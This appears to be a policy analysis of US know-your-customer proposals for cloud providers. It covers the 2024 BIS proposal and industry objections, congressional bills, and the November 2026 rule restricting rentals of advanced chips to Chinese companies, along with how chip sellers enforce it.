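Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown, accepted that identity checks wouldn't stop every malicious customer, but expected them to help providers identify some and deter others. Banks and shops check for stolen credit cards even though thieves adapt, because stopping careless thieves can still be worth the cost. Records can also help investigators after an attack, since payment details and login times may be better leads than a stolen name.

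A public laboratory's security staff would probably share much of the industry's doubt that identity checks stop hackers, but they would have less reason to doubt the checks on large AI customers. Someone who wants a server for an afternoon can use a stolen driving licence, but a customer spending $139 million on a training run needs a company, a bank account and engineers who talk to the provider for months. The realistic danger with such large customers is a genuine company that hides its owners, and catching it requires checking who owns it rather than checking an identity document.

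### Customers who leave for foreign clouds

The Software Alliance thought foreign customers would be more likely to choose a foreign provider if an American one made them wait for verification. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the effect to be strongest among business customers, who would have to disclose their owners and keep that information up to date. Japanese and German industry groups signed the CCIA (2024) joint letter, which is some evidence that companies abroad disliked the proposal.

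This objection combines two losses. Providers would lose revenue, which wouldn't matter to a public laboratory. The government would also lose some of its ability to see what customers are doing, a concern for anyone who supported the rule's aims. A hacker who moves to a careless provider abroad is harder to catch, and a foreign developer who moves there can train a model without any American company knowing.

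Feldgoise and Dohmen took the second loss seriously, although they had no cloud sales to protect. They asked BIS to delay reporting on foreign developers until allies had similar rules, mainly because they thought it would alienate allied governments and encourage developers to leave. Unlike the associations, they wanted BIS to go ahead with identity checks while working with allies.

The Software Alliance, CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition all predicted that customers would leave, but none estimated how many. The hyperscalers may have stood to lose fewer than they implied, because customers could perhaps have moved to the same company's foreign subsidiaries, which the proposal excluded. The smaller companies in the Internet Infrastructure Coalition had a stronger case, since many probably had no such subsidiary.

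The largest AI customers also have fewer foreign providers to switch to than customers who only need to host a website. To take a leading developer's business, a foreign provider needs a cluster of tens of thousands of advanced chips, and few had one in 2024.

### Providers who don't know what their customers train

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the department that providers cannot monitor the work their customers run and don't employ people who could judge whether a customer's model met the government's technical conditions. It wanted providers to be able to rely on a certificate from the customer.

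Research on workload detection suggests that providers can recognise much of this work from chip-hours and power readings, though they can't see how well a customer protects its model. The Software Alliance's own plan for customers to report themselves also implies that providers can recognise such work, since a provider could check for the customers' notices only if it knew which customers had enough compute for 10²⁶ operations.

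The associations had a stronger case when they objected to the definition of a reportable model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition observed that almost any AI model could help a criminal with something, even if it only generated telephone numbers to dial. Feldgoise and Dohmen read the definition nearly as broadly, concluding that any model that can write computer code would qualify. They too recommended a compute threshold, but warned that developers might split their work among several providers to stay below it.

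A public laboratory would therefore object to the definition and the questions about the customer's cybersecurity, but apart from the Stored Communications Act, it would have no obvious reason to object to counting chip-hours and reporting the total.

### Whether the department had the power

BIS based the proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the department would exceed this power by making providers collect documents from Americans who deal only with American companies. BIS could answer that it was regulating foreign accounts, and that providers had to ask Americans some questions to find them. No court tested either position because the department never issued a final rule.

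The two associations also relied on an exception in the Act that protects the flow of information across borders. The proposal covered content delivery networks and proxy services, which exist to transmit information. A federal judge used the same exception in 2020 when he blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, so a legal challenge would have had some precedent. The challenge would have been weaker against rules on renting AI chips, where the customer is buying computation.

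On procedure, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that BIS could not leave the technical conditions for reportable models to interpretive rules. It said the conditions would create new legal duties, since nobody could tell from the proposal alone which models counted. This seems right, and BIS could easily fix the problem by putting a threshold in the rule itself and asking for comments on it.

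The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) claimed that logging customers' IP addresses would break the federal law on pen registers, devices that record whom a person contacts. This is one of the weaker legal arguments, because the law has exceptions for running a service, protecting it from abuse, and cases where the user consents, and providers already log IP addresses for security.

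Most of these objections concern legal limits, so a public laboratory with no profit motive could raise them too. But Congress could remove nearly all of them by giving the Commerce Department the legal authority it lacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce instead asked the government to "revise or rescind" Trump's 2021 order, and rescinding it would have ended the effort.

### Costs

BIS had estimated that a provider could check a customer in 20 minutes for $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with a 2022 survey of global banks, in which one customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 employees working on these reviews, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 a month. If those employees did nothing else, even a bank with 500 of them and 4,000 reviews a month would spend about 22 staff hours on each review.

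The survey came from Fenergo, which sells customer-checking software to banks and benefits when manual checks look expensive. A large bank's business clients also tend to have more complicated ownership than someone renting a single server, so the coalition was comparing the wrong kinds of customer. However, BIS's figure of 20 minutes was surely too low for a company with several foreign owners.

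| Cost of one check | Cost of 1.8 million checks a year | Share of a $1,000 contract | Share of a $100 million contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $39 (BIS) | $72 million | 3.9% | 0.00004% |
| $500 (bank survey, low) | $919 million | 50% | 0.0005% |
| $4,500 (bank survey, high) | $8.3 billion | 450% | 0.0045% |

The number of checks in the table comes from BIS's high case, in which 1,837 firms each check 1,000 new accounts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this was also too low. It cited a census category for web hosting and computing infrastructure that includes more than 17,000 businesses. At BIS's high-case cost per firm, that many businesses would bring the total to about $1.6 billion a year. The coalition also mentioned the nearly 200 million existing websites, but that figure is much less useful because it includes American sites and doesn't measure how many new foreign accounts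 providers would open each year.

One member of the coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identity program. BIS had estimated two weeks of one manager's time, worth about $9,400. The member has a stake in the outcome and nobody has checked its figure, but it includes software and secure storage, which BIS left out.

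CCIA added that several providers offer free protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic, and that they couldn't afford to check everyone who used it. A public laboratory with a fixed budget would have the same problem. Cost is therefore a sound objection to checking millions of small accounts, but not to checking the customers who rent large AI clusters, because even the survey's highest figure is trivial compared with such a contract. The delay from checks also matters less for these customers, since a developer ordering thousands of chips often waits months for them anyway.

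### What commenters wanted instead

Most of the associations preferred the abuse deterrence program, which BIS had offered as a way to avoid the identity checks. They wanted to make it the main requirement or at least much easier to use. Their members already did much of the work it required.

| Commenter | Identity checks | Reports on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA and ten other associations | Put more emphasis on deterrence programs | Write a separate rule and consider limiting it to countries of concern |
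| Software Alliance | Narrow them and make exemptions easier to get | Let customers report themselves above 10²⁶ operations |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Withdraw them, or exempt mass-market services | Let providers rely on customers' certificates |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Make deterrence programs the normal route | No proposal |
| Feldgoise and Dohmen | Proceed, and refine them with providers | Wait for allies to adopt similar rules |
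| Center for AI Policy | Keep them and inspect how providers apply them | Extend them to help with weapons of mass destruction |

The Software Alliance wanted providers that met recognised standards, such as those for international cybersecurity certificates, to qualify for the exemption without applying. If BIS insisted on applications, the alliance asked for a deadline for BIS's decision, a temporary exemption while the provider waited, and a right of appeal. These requests are reasonable because, under the draft, a provider could spend heavily on a deterrence program and then lose the exemption at any time.

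The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, supported the same change and suggested that providers form a consortium, which might attract foreign companies. The institute does not sell cloud services, but it had gathered advice from the industry and was developing the idea with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a signatory of the joint letter.

A deterrence program makes sense against hackers because providers can detect activity such as scanning other networks or sending large amounts of spam. It would do little about AI training, because a restricted Chinese company that rents chips to train a model behaves like any other good customer, and a team looking for abuse would not notice it. BIS evidently saw the difference, since the exemption didn't cover the AI reports.

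Limiting the reports to countries of concern has a similar weakness. It would spare developers in allied countries, which addresses one of Feldgoise and Dohmen's worries. But a provider can apply the limit only if it knows who really owns its customers, and the same joint letter argued for less emphasis on identifying those owners. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary in another country, and the provider might have no reason to look further.

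Some smaller requests would also have weakened the rule. The Software Alliance asked to cut the period for keeping records from two years to 90 days, partly to protect privacy. Some government hackers stay hidden in a network for years, so a provider would often have deleted the records before anyone knew to ask for them. The alliance also opposed criminal penalties, but conceded that the civil ones, which the companies it represents would have to pay, were "more than sufficient".

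The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took the opposite view from the industry in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024). It thought BIS would spend too much effort reading written procedures and too little checking whether providers followed them. It wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of cases every year, showing how it had applied its identity or deterrence program to real customers.

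Reviewing a random sample of a provider's files is one of the few suggestions in the comments that directly addresses the provider's incentive to do the minimum. A provider can buy an impressive set of procedures, but it would find it harder to make randomly chosen files look good if nobody did the work. BIS, rather than the provider, should choose the files so that the sample is truly random. BIS would also have to solve the Stored Communications Act problem before it could look at customers' names.

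### Microsoft's position in 2023 and 2024

Microsoft had publicly asked for KYC less than a year before opposing much of the proposal. Its *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023 with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith, proposed licences for developers of highly capable AI models and for the data centers that run them. It also proposed a version of KYC, adapted from banking, in which developers of powerful models would know which cloud their models ran on and, for sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with a customer would know who that customer was.

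The two positions are compatible in principle. The blueprint was about powerful AI models, whereas the 2024 proposal would have applied to a foreigner renting one small server. Microsoft was still arguing for "targeted" KYC requirements in 2024, according to Friedman's headline. The Software Alliance, which counts Microsoft as a member, told the department that KYC requirements could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models.

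The Software Alliance's plan asks somewhat less of cloud providers than Microsoft's blueprint did. The blueprint would have made the company with the direct relationship, often the cloud provider, responsible for knowing the customer. Under the Software Alliance's plan, the provider would only check that the customer had filed a notice. This is hardly a broken promise by Microsoft, since the blueprint did not commit it to reporting its customers' training runs to the government, and the Software Alliance also speaks for dozens of other companies.

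Microsoft's commercial interest was the same in both years. Checks on a few large AI customers cost it almost nothing because it already knows them, and a licensing system would be easier for Microsoft to bear than for a small competitor. Checks on millions of ordinary accounts would be expensive, and reports to the government could annoy its best customers. Microsoft supported the checks on large AI customers and resisted the broader checks and the reports. A purely self-interested company would do the same, but so would one that sincerely believed in checking only where the danger was greatest, so we can't tell Microsoft's motive from its comments. Support for a specific rule that made it lose a large customer would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

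### The attempts in Congress

The 2024 comments were mainly about hackers and information, while the dispute in Congress was about China, whose companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The July 2023 bill that Egan and Heim mention would have barred such rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would instead let the Commerce Department require a licence when someone abroad uses a controlled chip over the internet, as it already can when a company ships the chip itself. The cost to cloud providers would depend on how the department used that power.

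The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Supporters reintroduced it that year. In October 2025, the Associated Press' *US government allowed and even helped US firms sell tech* reported four failed attempts to close the rental gap since September 2024, the latest in September 2025. More than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and trade associations had tried to influence the proposals, according to disclosure reports the AP examined.

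In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act again, and the bill went back to the Senate, where the earlier version had stalled. To become law, it still needed a Senate vote and the president's signature.

The Associated Press also found that US technology and telecommunications companies and their associations had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who listed important bills on trade with China. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, partly blamed the companies' "big wallet" for the lack of progress. The companies usually argue publicly that more export restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips. AWS did not respond on the record to the journalists' questions about the rental gap.

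### What lobbying records can show

US law requires lobbyists to file a quarterly report that names the client and the lobbyists, lists the bills and issues they worked on, and gives a rounded total of what the client paid. The report doesn't have to state whether the client supported or opposed a bill, and it doesn't break down the total by issue. A company that spent $3 million in a quarter and listed 40 bills might have spent most of it lobbying on tax bills.

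The figure of more than 100 lobbyists shows that the industry cared about the proposals, but not that all of them were working to defeat the proposals. Some may have wanted only an exemption or a clearer definition. The reports also can't show that lobbying caused the failures, because most bills in Congress fail anyway and senators may have had their own objections. A stronger case would need evidence such as a company's draft amendment that later appeared in the bill, or testimony from the staff who removed a clause.

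The reports are better evidence that the companies cared about the rules, because a company that expected neither to lose money nor to gain anything from a rule would have little reason to pay people to track it.

### A restriction that cloud companies supported

Cloud companies' positions on the GAIN AI Act show more clearly what they wanted. The bill, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill and that Amazon had privately told Senate staff it supported the bill. Nvidia, which would have lost sales, opposed it. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December.

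Microsoft and Amazon supported a limit on selling chips to China while their industry lobbied heavily over proposals to limit renting chips to China. The commercial explanation is that both companies buy enormous numbers of chips, so they would have benefited from priority in buying them, at Nvidia's expense. Controls on rentals would have lost the cloud companies customers.

There is also a reasonable policy case for treating rentals and sales differently. As Egan and Heim had pointed out, a provider can cut off access to a rented chip, but an exporter can't recall one it has sold. On that view, Chinese companies should rent chips rather than buy them, and a cloud company could support the GAIN AI Act and oppose a ban on rentals for reasons other than profit. But this reasoning depends on providers finding out who their customers are, and the cloud industry had spent much of its 2024 comments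 asking to do less of that.

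## Rentals to Chinese companies and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips rented them from data centers in other countries. These customers placed very large orders, US officials disliked the trade, and the law was unclear. Their contracts are the closest thing to a test of how cloud providers treat profitable customers whom the government would like them to refuse.

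### How the gap arose

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The wording did not mention companies that keep their chips in Malaysia and let Chinese customers log in to them, and BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules.

BIS came closer to objecting in May 2025. According to Mondaq, it said that supplying chips to a provider that trains models for Chinese companies raised a "red flag", because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter that sees a red flag has to ask more questions before it ships, but can go ahead if the answers are satisfactory, as they presumably would have been from a provider training a shopping assistant for Alibaba.

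By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, mostly in data centers owned by non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). Chinese companies did more training there after April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans.

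Hürriyet Daily News reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites research that puts the share so far at about 24 percent. Both figures are rough because neither the renters nor the data centers publish their capacity. But the chip shortage inside China makes them believable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* estimates that the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 is at most 3.5 million, while demand is well over 5 million.

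### What the providers knew

The largest known contract is with an American company, Oracle. Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Running that many chips all year would take 876 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.8 billion at $2 an hour and $6.3 billion at the late-November rate for Nvidia's newer B300. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business was earning about $30 billion a year, so Tencent might account for 6 to 21 percent of that.

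Oracle had dealt with large Chinese customers before. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He gave no contract sizes.

Smaller providers built their businesses on such customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, and banks had agreed to finance the project (Financial Times, republished as CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). Both companies knew what the chips were for, and the banks almost certainly did too.

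Identity checks would have made no difference in either case, because Oracle could tell that Tencent is Chinese without them. KYC helps the government only if the provider has a reason to act on what it learns, and before November 2026 a provider that identified a Chinese customer could apparently keep serving it.

The contracts show that official disapproval alone didn't stop Oracle, which also sells cloud services to the Defense Department. They don't show that providers would have broken a clear law for the same money, because BIS had advised that such services were outside its rules. Some providers may have turned Chinese customers away, but a refusal leaves no contract for a journalist to find, so the known cases probably make providers look more willing to serve these customers than they were.

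### Lawful rentals and alleged violations

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, also rented chips to Chinese companies. US authorities suspect that it may have illegally diverted chips to China as well, according to Reuters' *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*. The Justice Department is investigating whether it broke export rules, and in late November the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to ship it controlled goods (Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't establish that Megaspeed committed a crime.

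The position of Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, is less clear. The White House said Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it is not allowed to import into China, through a facility in Thailand. If Moonshot only rented the chips, it may have done the same as Tencent.

BIS then made the two kinds of case harder to tell apart by announcing that some rentals had needed a licence since 2023. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS said when explaining the November rule that the phrase "for an entity" had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, for example one that paid for them indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

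| Arrangement | Before November 2026 | Under the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moving restricted chips into China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal |
| Foreign data center used mainly by one Chinese company | Widely treated as legal; BIS now says it needed a licence | Needs a licence |
| Foreign data center renting a smaller share to a Chinese company | Apparently legal | Needs a licence above a threshold |
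| US data center renting to a Chinese company | Apparently legal | Outside the rule's text |

A provider that built a site for one Chinese tenant in 2024 must now decide whether to disclose the contract to BIS. Disclosing it means admitting to something that BIS's published advice seemed to allow, but if the provider stays silent and BIS later finds the contract, the provider loses the credit for disclosing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that companies speak to a lawyer first.

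### The licence threshold

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies had to comply at once while BIS collected comments until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, a covered company access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others.

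Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips, so 758 H100s are enough to exceed 12 million. For the B300, 223 chips are enough, according to National Law Review (2026).

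This is a low threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations a year, so they would need more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ run used as an example earlier. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. Tencent's 100,000 chips are at least 130 times the threshold, if they are H100s or better.

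BIS counts the computing power a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. The provider therefore doesn't have to estimate the size of a training run or distinguish training from inference. It needs to know how many chips it has made available, which is on the bill. It also needs to know who is behind the customer, and the bill may not show that.

Chips split among several buildings still count together toward the threshold if the sites share work as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a provider must also combine the chips of separate customers. Three unrelated Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each would each be well below the threshold but would exceed it combined.

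The rule also covers customers who use the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. A Singapore laboratory that rents the chips is covered if it trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. A provider can fairly easily find out where the laboratory has its headquarters, but the laboratory may not want to reveal its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

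### Customer checks passed up to the chip seller

BIS put the main duty to investigate on the company that sells or ships the chips. That company must collect records of the data center's KYC checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must show whether people or companies in China, Macau or the other listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers.

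This check goes further than the headquarters test that triggers a licence. A German start-up with a Chinese minority investor probably doesn't need a licence for its rentals, but the data center would still have to identify the investor and give the seller enough information to judge. The 2024 proposal would have covered only owners with 25 percent or substantial control. BIS wanted the wider check to stop companies from escaping through restructurings and spinoffs, according to National Law Review.

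If the data center refuses to answer, or can't, the seller faces a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a restricted use, and must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. The November rule therefore counts missing information against the seller, whereas under the 2024 proposal a provider that had never bought monitoring software had a fair defence.

The duties continue after delivery. A data center that buys chips for a Japanese customer and later rents them to a Chinese one has made what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a "transfer", even though the chips never moved, and it needs a licence if it passes the threshold. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. National Law Review reports that sellers who ship without a licence must warn buyers of this in writing and tell them to follow BIS's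 customer guidance. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* first tells companies to decide whether a deal contains red flags, and states that it doesn't change or interpret the regulations.

Sending the information through the seller may also avoid some problems with the Stored Communications Act, because the seller is a private company. But Nvidia has invested in some cloud companies, and data centers may not want to describe their customers to a supplier that part-owns a competitor.

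### Existing contracts and recommendation systems

A data center that already supplied a "significant volume of compute power" to companies from the listed countries had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wanted to continue. BIS has to have granted the licence by that date, so applying by then isn't enough. BIS did not define "significant", although it seems to have had the 12 million threshold in mind.

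BIS will decide applications case by case. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. If BIS is slow, a provider may have to disconnect a paying customer even though it was never refused a licence. A cautious provider would start looking for a replacement customer in December, which would give it less reason to pursue the application.

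The rule exempts computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks or suggests products or content, like the software used by online shops and social media companies. The exemption does not cover any system that generates new text, images or software. ByteDance could perhaps use the exemption for TikTok's feed. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it has made.

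Here the provider needs to know what its customer is computing, so it again faces the problems of recognising a workload. The same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a provider without monitoring would have to rely on the customer's word. Katten also noticed that the document contradicts itself. BIS's explanation gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, but the regulation exempts them.

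### Five countries, and data centers in the United States

Separately, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because it sees a high risk of diversion in those countries. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the shipments.

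A hyperscaler can therefore keep importing chips into Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. This helps American providers win business in the region, but it doesn't let them keep Chinese customers. WilmerHale notes that the data center control has no exception for American operators, so Oracle would apparently need a licence to go on serving Tencent.

The data center control restricts exports to foreign countries and transfers within them, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States, as National Law Review explains. A Chinese company that lost access to rented chips in Malaysia could apparently rent the same number in Texas, unless it was barred for some other reason. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required the Texas provider to identify the company.

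If Chinese companies moved their rentals to the United States, the government would have some advantages, since it can subpoena an American provider and order it to stop renting to them. But leaving out American data centers makes little sense if the rule is meant to keep advanced computing power from Chinese developers. They were probably left out because BIS controls exports, and the bill that would let it control remote access itself had not passed the Senate.

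### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On this view, the control only adds one more forbidden use to the existing rules. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows that the buyer will use them for something forbidden, and its regulations already treated a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer.

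WilmerHale is doubtful, because of BIS's earlier advice about computing services and because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. The strongest part of the rule is the control on new shipments, where a seller actually exports something. The weakest is the requirement that operators get a licence to keep renting out chips they legally imported years ago, since WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

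No court had tested these arguments by early December 2026, and it may be some time before one does. Congress exempted export controls from much of the usual court review of agency decisions. The companies with the best reason to sue also depend on BIS for licences, so they may not want to begin their dealings with it by suing.

BIS also stated in its announcement, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS may not have wanted the rule, but it has to process the licences and find the violators.

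### Losing chips as the penalty

The November rule keeps fines, the main threat in the 2024 proposal, but a provider that doesn't screen its customers now also risks being unable to buy chips. The chip seller asks for the information before shipping and has its own reasons not to ship without it, so no official has to catch the provider.

The effect can be large for a growing company. In the earlier example, a provider would make $30 million on a $100 million contract with a barred customer. If it also expects to earn $300 million from chips it hasn't bought yet, refusing the customer is the better choice when there is more than a 10 percent chance that its supplier will find out and stop selling to it, even if BIS never fines anyone. If the provider can rent 90 percent of the capacity to others instead, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

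BIS can apply the same pressure directly by putting a company on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, or by telling suppliers by letter that they need a licence for a particular customer. It can do either without proving a violation in court.

The threat is much weaker against a provider that isn't expanding. As Oracle's older chips show, a company with enough machines could keep renting them out for years without needing anything from a supplier. It would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers, but BIS would have to find any violation itself.

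A dishonest provider can also give its supplier a customer list that looks clean but includes a front company. The supplier has to obtain "sufficient information", and if the papers look right, it probably has no knowledge of anything wrong. It is then tempted, like a cloud provider, to collect respectable documents and check no further. Suppliers are even further from the end user, so they may find a lie harder to spot.

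### Whether a chip seller is a better enforcer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried a customer-checking condition in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed companies to sell some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China under licence. The rule required the buyer to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to US customers.

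That condition relies on a buyer in China to screen its own users, and US officials have little chance of inspecting the buyer's records. The trade ended too soon to provide much evidence of how well such promises work. By late November, Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Nvidia's own limit on cloud companies affected providers more. The Financial Times reported that in summer 2026 Nvidia's sales staff told cloud companies worldwide that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. The instruction was verbal and applied only to new contracts, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to AFP (Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*). Nvidia also cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half and required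 Southeast Asian companies seeking to become official cloud partners to use its tracking software.

The limit was generous to Chinese renters. A provider with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the threshold that BIS chose a few months later. The limit also matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, under which the export is illegal if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center. Nvidia may have chosen the figure to comply with that reading.

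After the November rule, the companies that sell Nvidia's chips went much further and told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers altogether if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report that Singh describes in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Nvidia also told Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Financial Times.

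| Measure | Chinese business allowed | What the provider must show |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's limit, summer 2026 | Up to 49 percent, in new contracts | Enough non-Chinese customers |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP, or more with a licence | Who owns or controls its customers |
| Chip sellers' warning, November 2026 | None | That it has no Chinese customers |

A chip seller such as Nvidia loses less by refusing a Chinese customer than a cloud provider does. While chips are scarce, the seller can sell the same chip to somebody else at the same price. A cloud provider in Malaysia already has a building full of machines, and the customer renting them may be hard to replace. The provider may also earn more from Chinese customers than from others. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese company would, and none of that premium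 would go to Nvidia.

Providers also have few other places to buy chips, and AMD's advanced chips fall under the same rule. Chip sellers therefore come much closer than cloud companies to meeting Kraakman's condition, which is that a wrongdoer can't switch to a more lenient gatekeeper. BIS can also watch a few chip companies more closely than it can watch over a thousand cloud companies.

Nvidia profits from Chinese demand even when Chinese companies rent its chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although this includes some sales in Taiwan and China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for selling chips to Chinese companies so that they keep depending on American technology. When AFP asked about the 51 percent limit, Nvidia answered that clouds using American chips should "win business everywhere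 they can".

Nvidia supplied the Southeast Asian boom for years before it set any known limit on Chinese renters, and it acted when Washington was paying close attention. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects that claim. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and the halt on shipments became public three days later. Nvidia therefore had an unusually strong reason to look strict. The evidence suggests that a chip seller under political pressure enforces more effectively than a cloud provider, but it is weak evidence that a chip seller would do so without that pressure.

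Fearful sellers also block business that the rule allows. It permits small rentals to Chinese companies and large ones with a licence, but a seller that bans all Chinese customers avoids having to assess them. The halt in four countries affected providers regardless of their customers' nationality. Firmus Grid, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, was planning two Malaysian data centers for OpenAI and had agreed to rent computing power to Meta, according to Indian Defense News. Its chips might qualify for the exemption for American companies if BIS counts OpenAI or Meta as the end user, but a cautious supplier would wait for BIS to confirm this.

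### The first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Alibaba said the next day that the rule might affect some of its plans for data centers abroad. China's government called the rule "economic coercion". Lau's remark is fairly good evidence that the rentals mattered, because a listed company has little to gain from telling investors that its products will be late.

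Some of the bankers financing Aolani's ByteDance project quickly stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal, the Financial Times reported. Katten advises lenders to check a data center's customers before they lend and to treat a breach of export rules as a default. If lenders follow this advice, a neocloud will have to satisfy its bank as well as its chip supplier.

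American providers may gain some customers and lose others. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that data center operators in Asia began offering spare capacity to US buyers, and that sellers discussed deals for thousands of B300 chips that had been meant for sites serving Chinese renters. The rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 about a month later. The lower price reduces costs for American cloud companies that rent extra capacity, but it also reduces income for those that have to sell it.

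If a provider could immediately replace a Chinese customer at the lower price, it would lose $7 million on a $100 million contract, and the rule would be fairly cheap to obey. If the machines stood idle instead, it would lose $30 million of profit. A price index doesn't show how many machines are idle, and a Singapore company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Investors' doubts about AI spending may also have pushed the price down.

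Governments in the region have also begun to react. Commerce has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could help expose a data center that misled its supplier, for example if it claimed to have few customers but used a lot of power.

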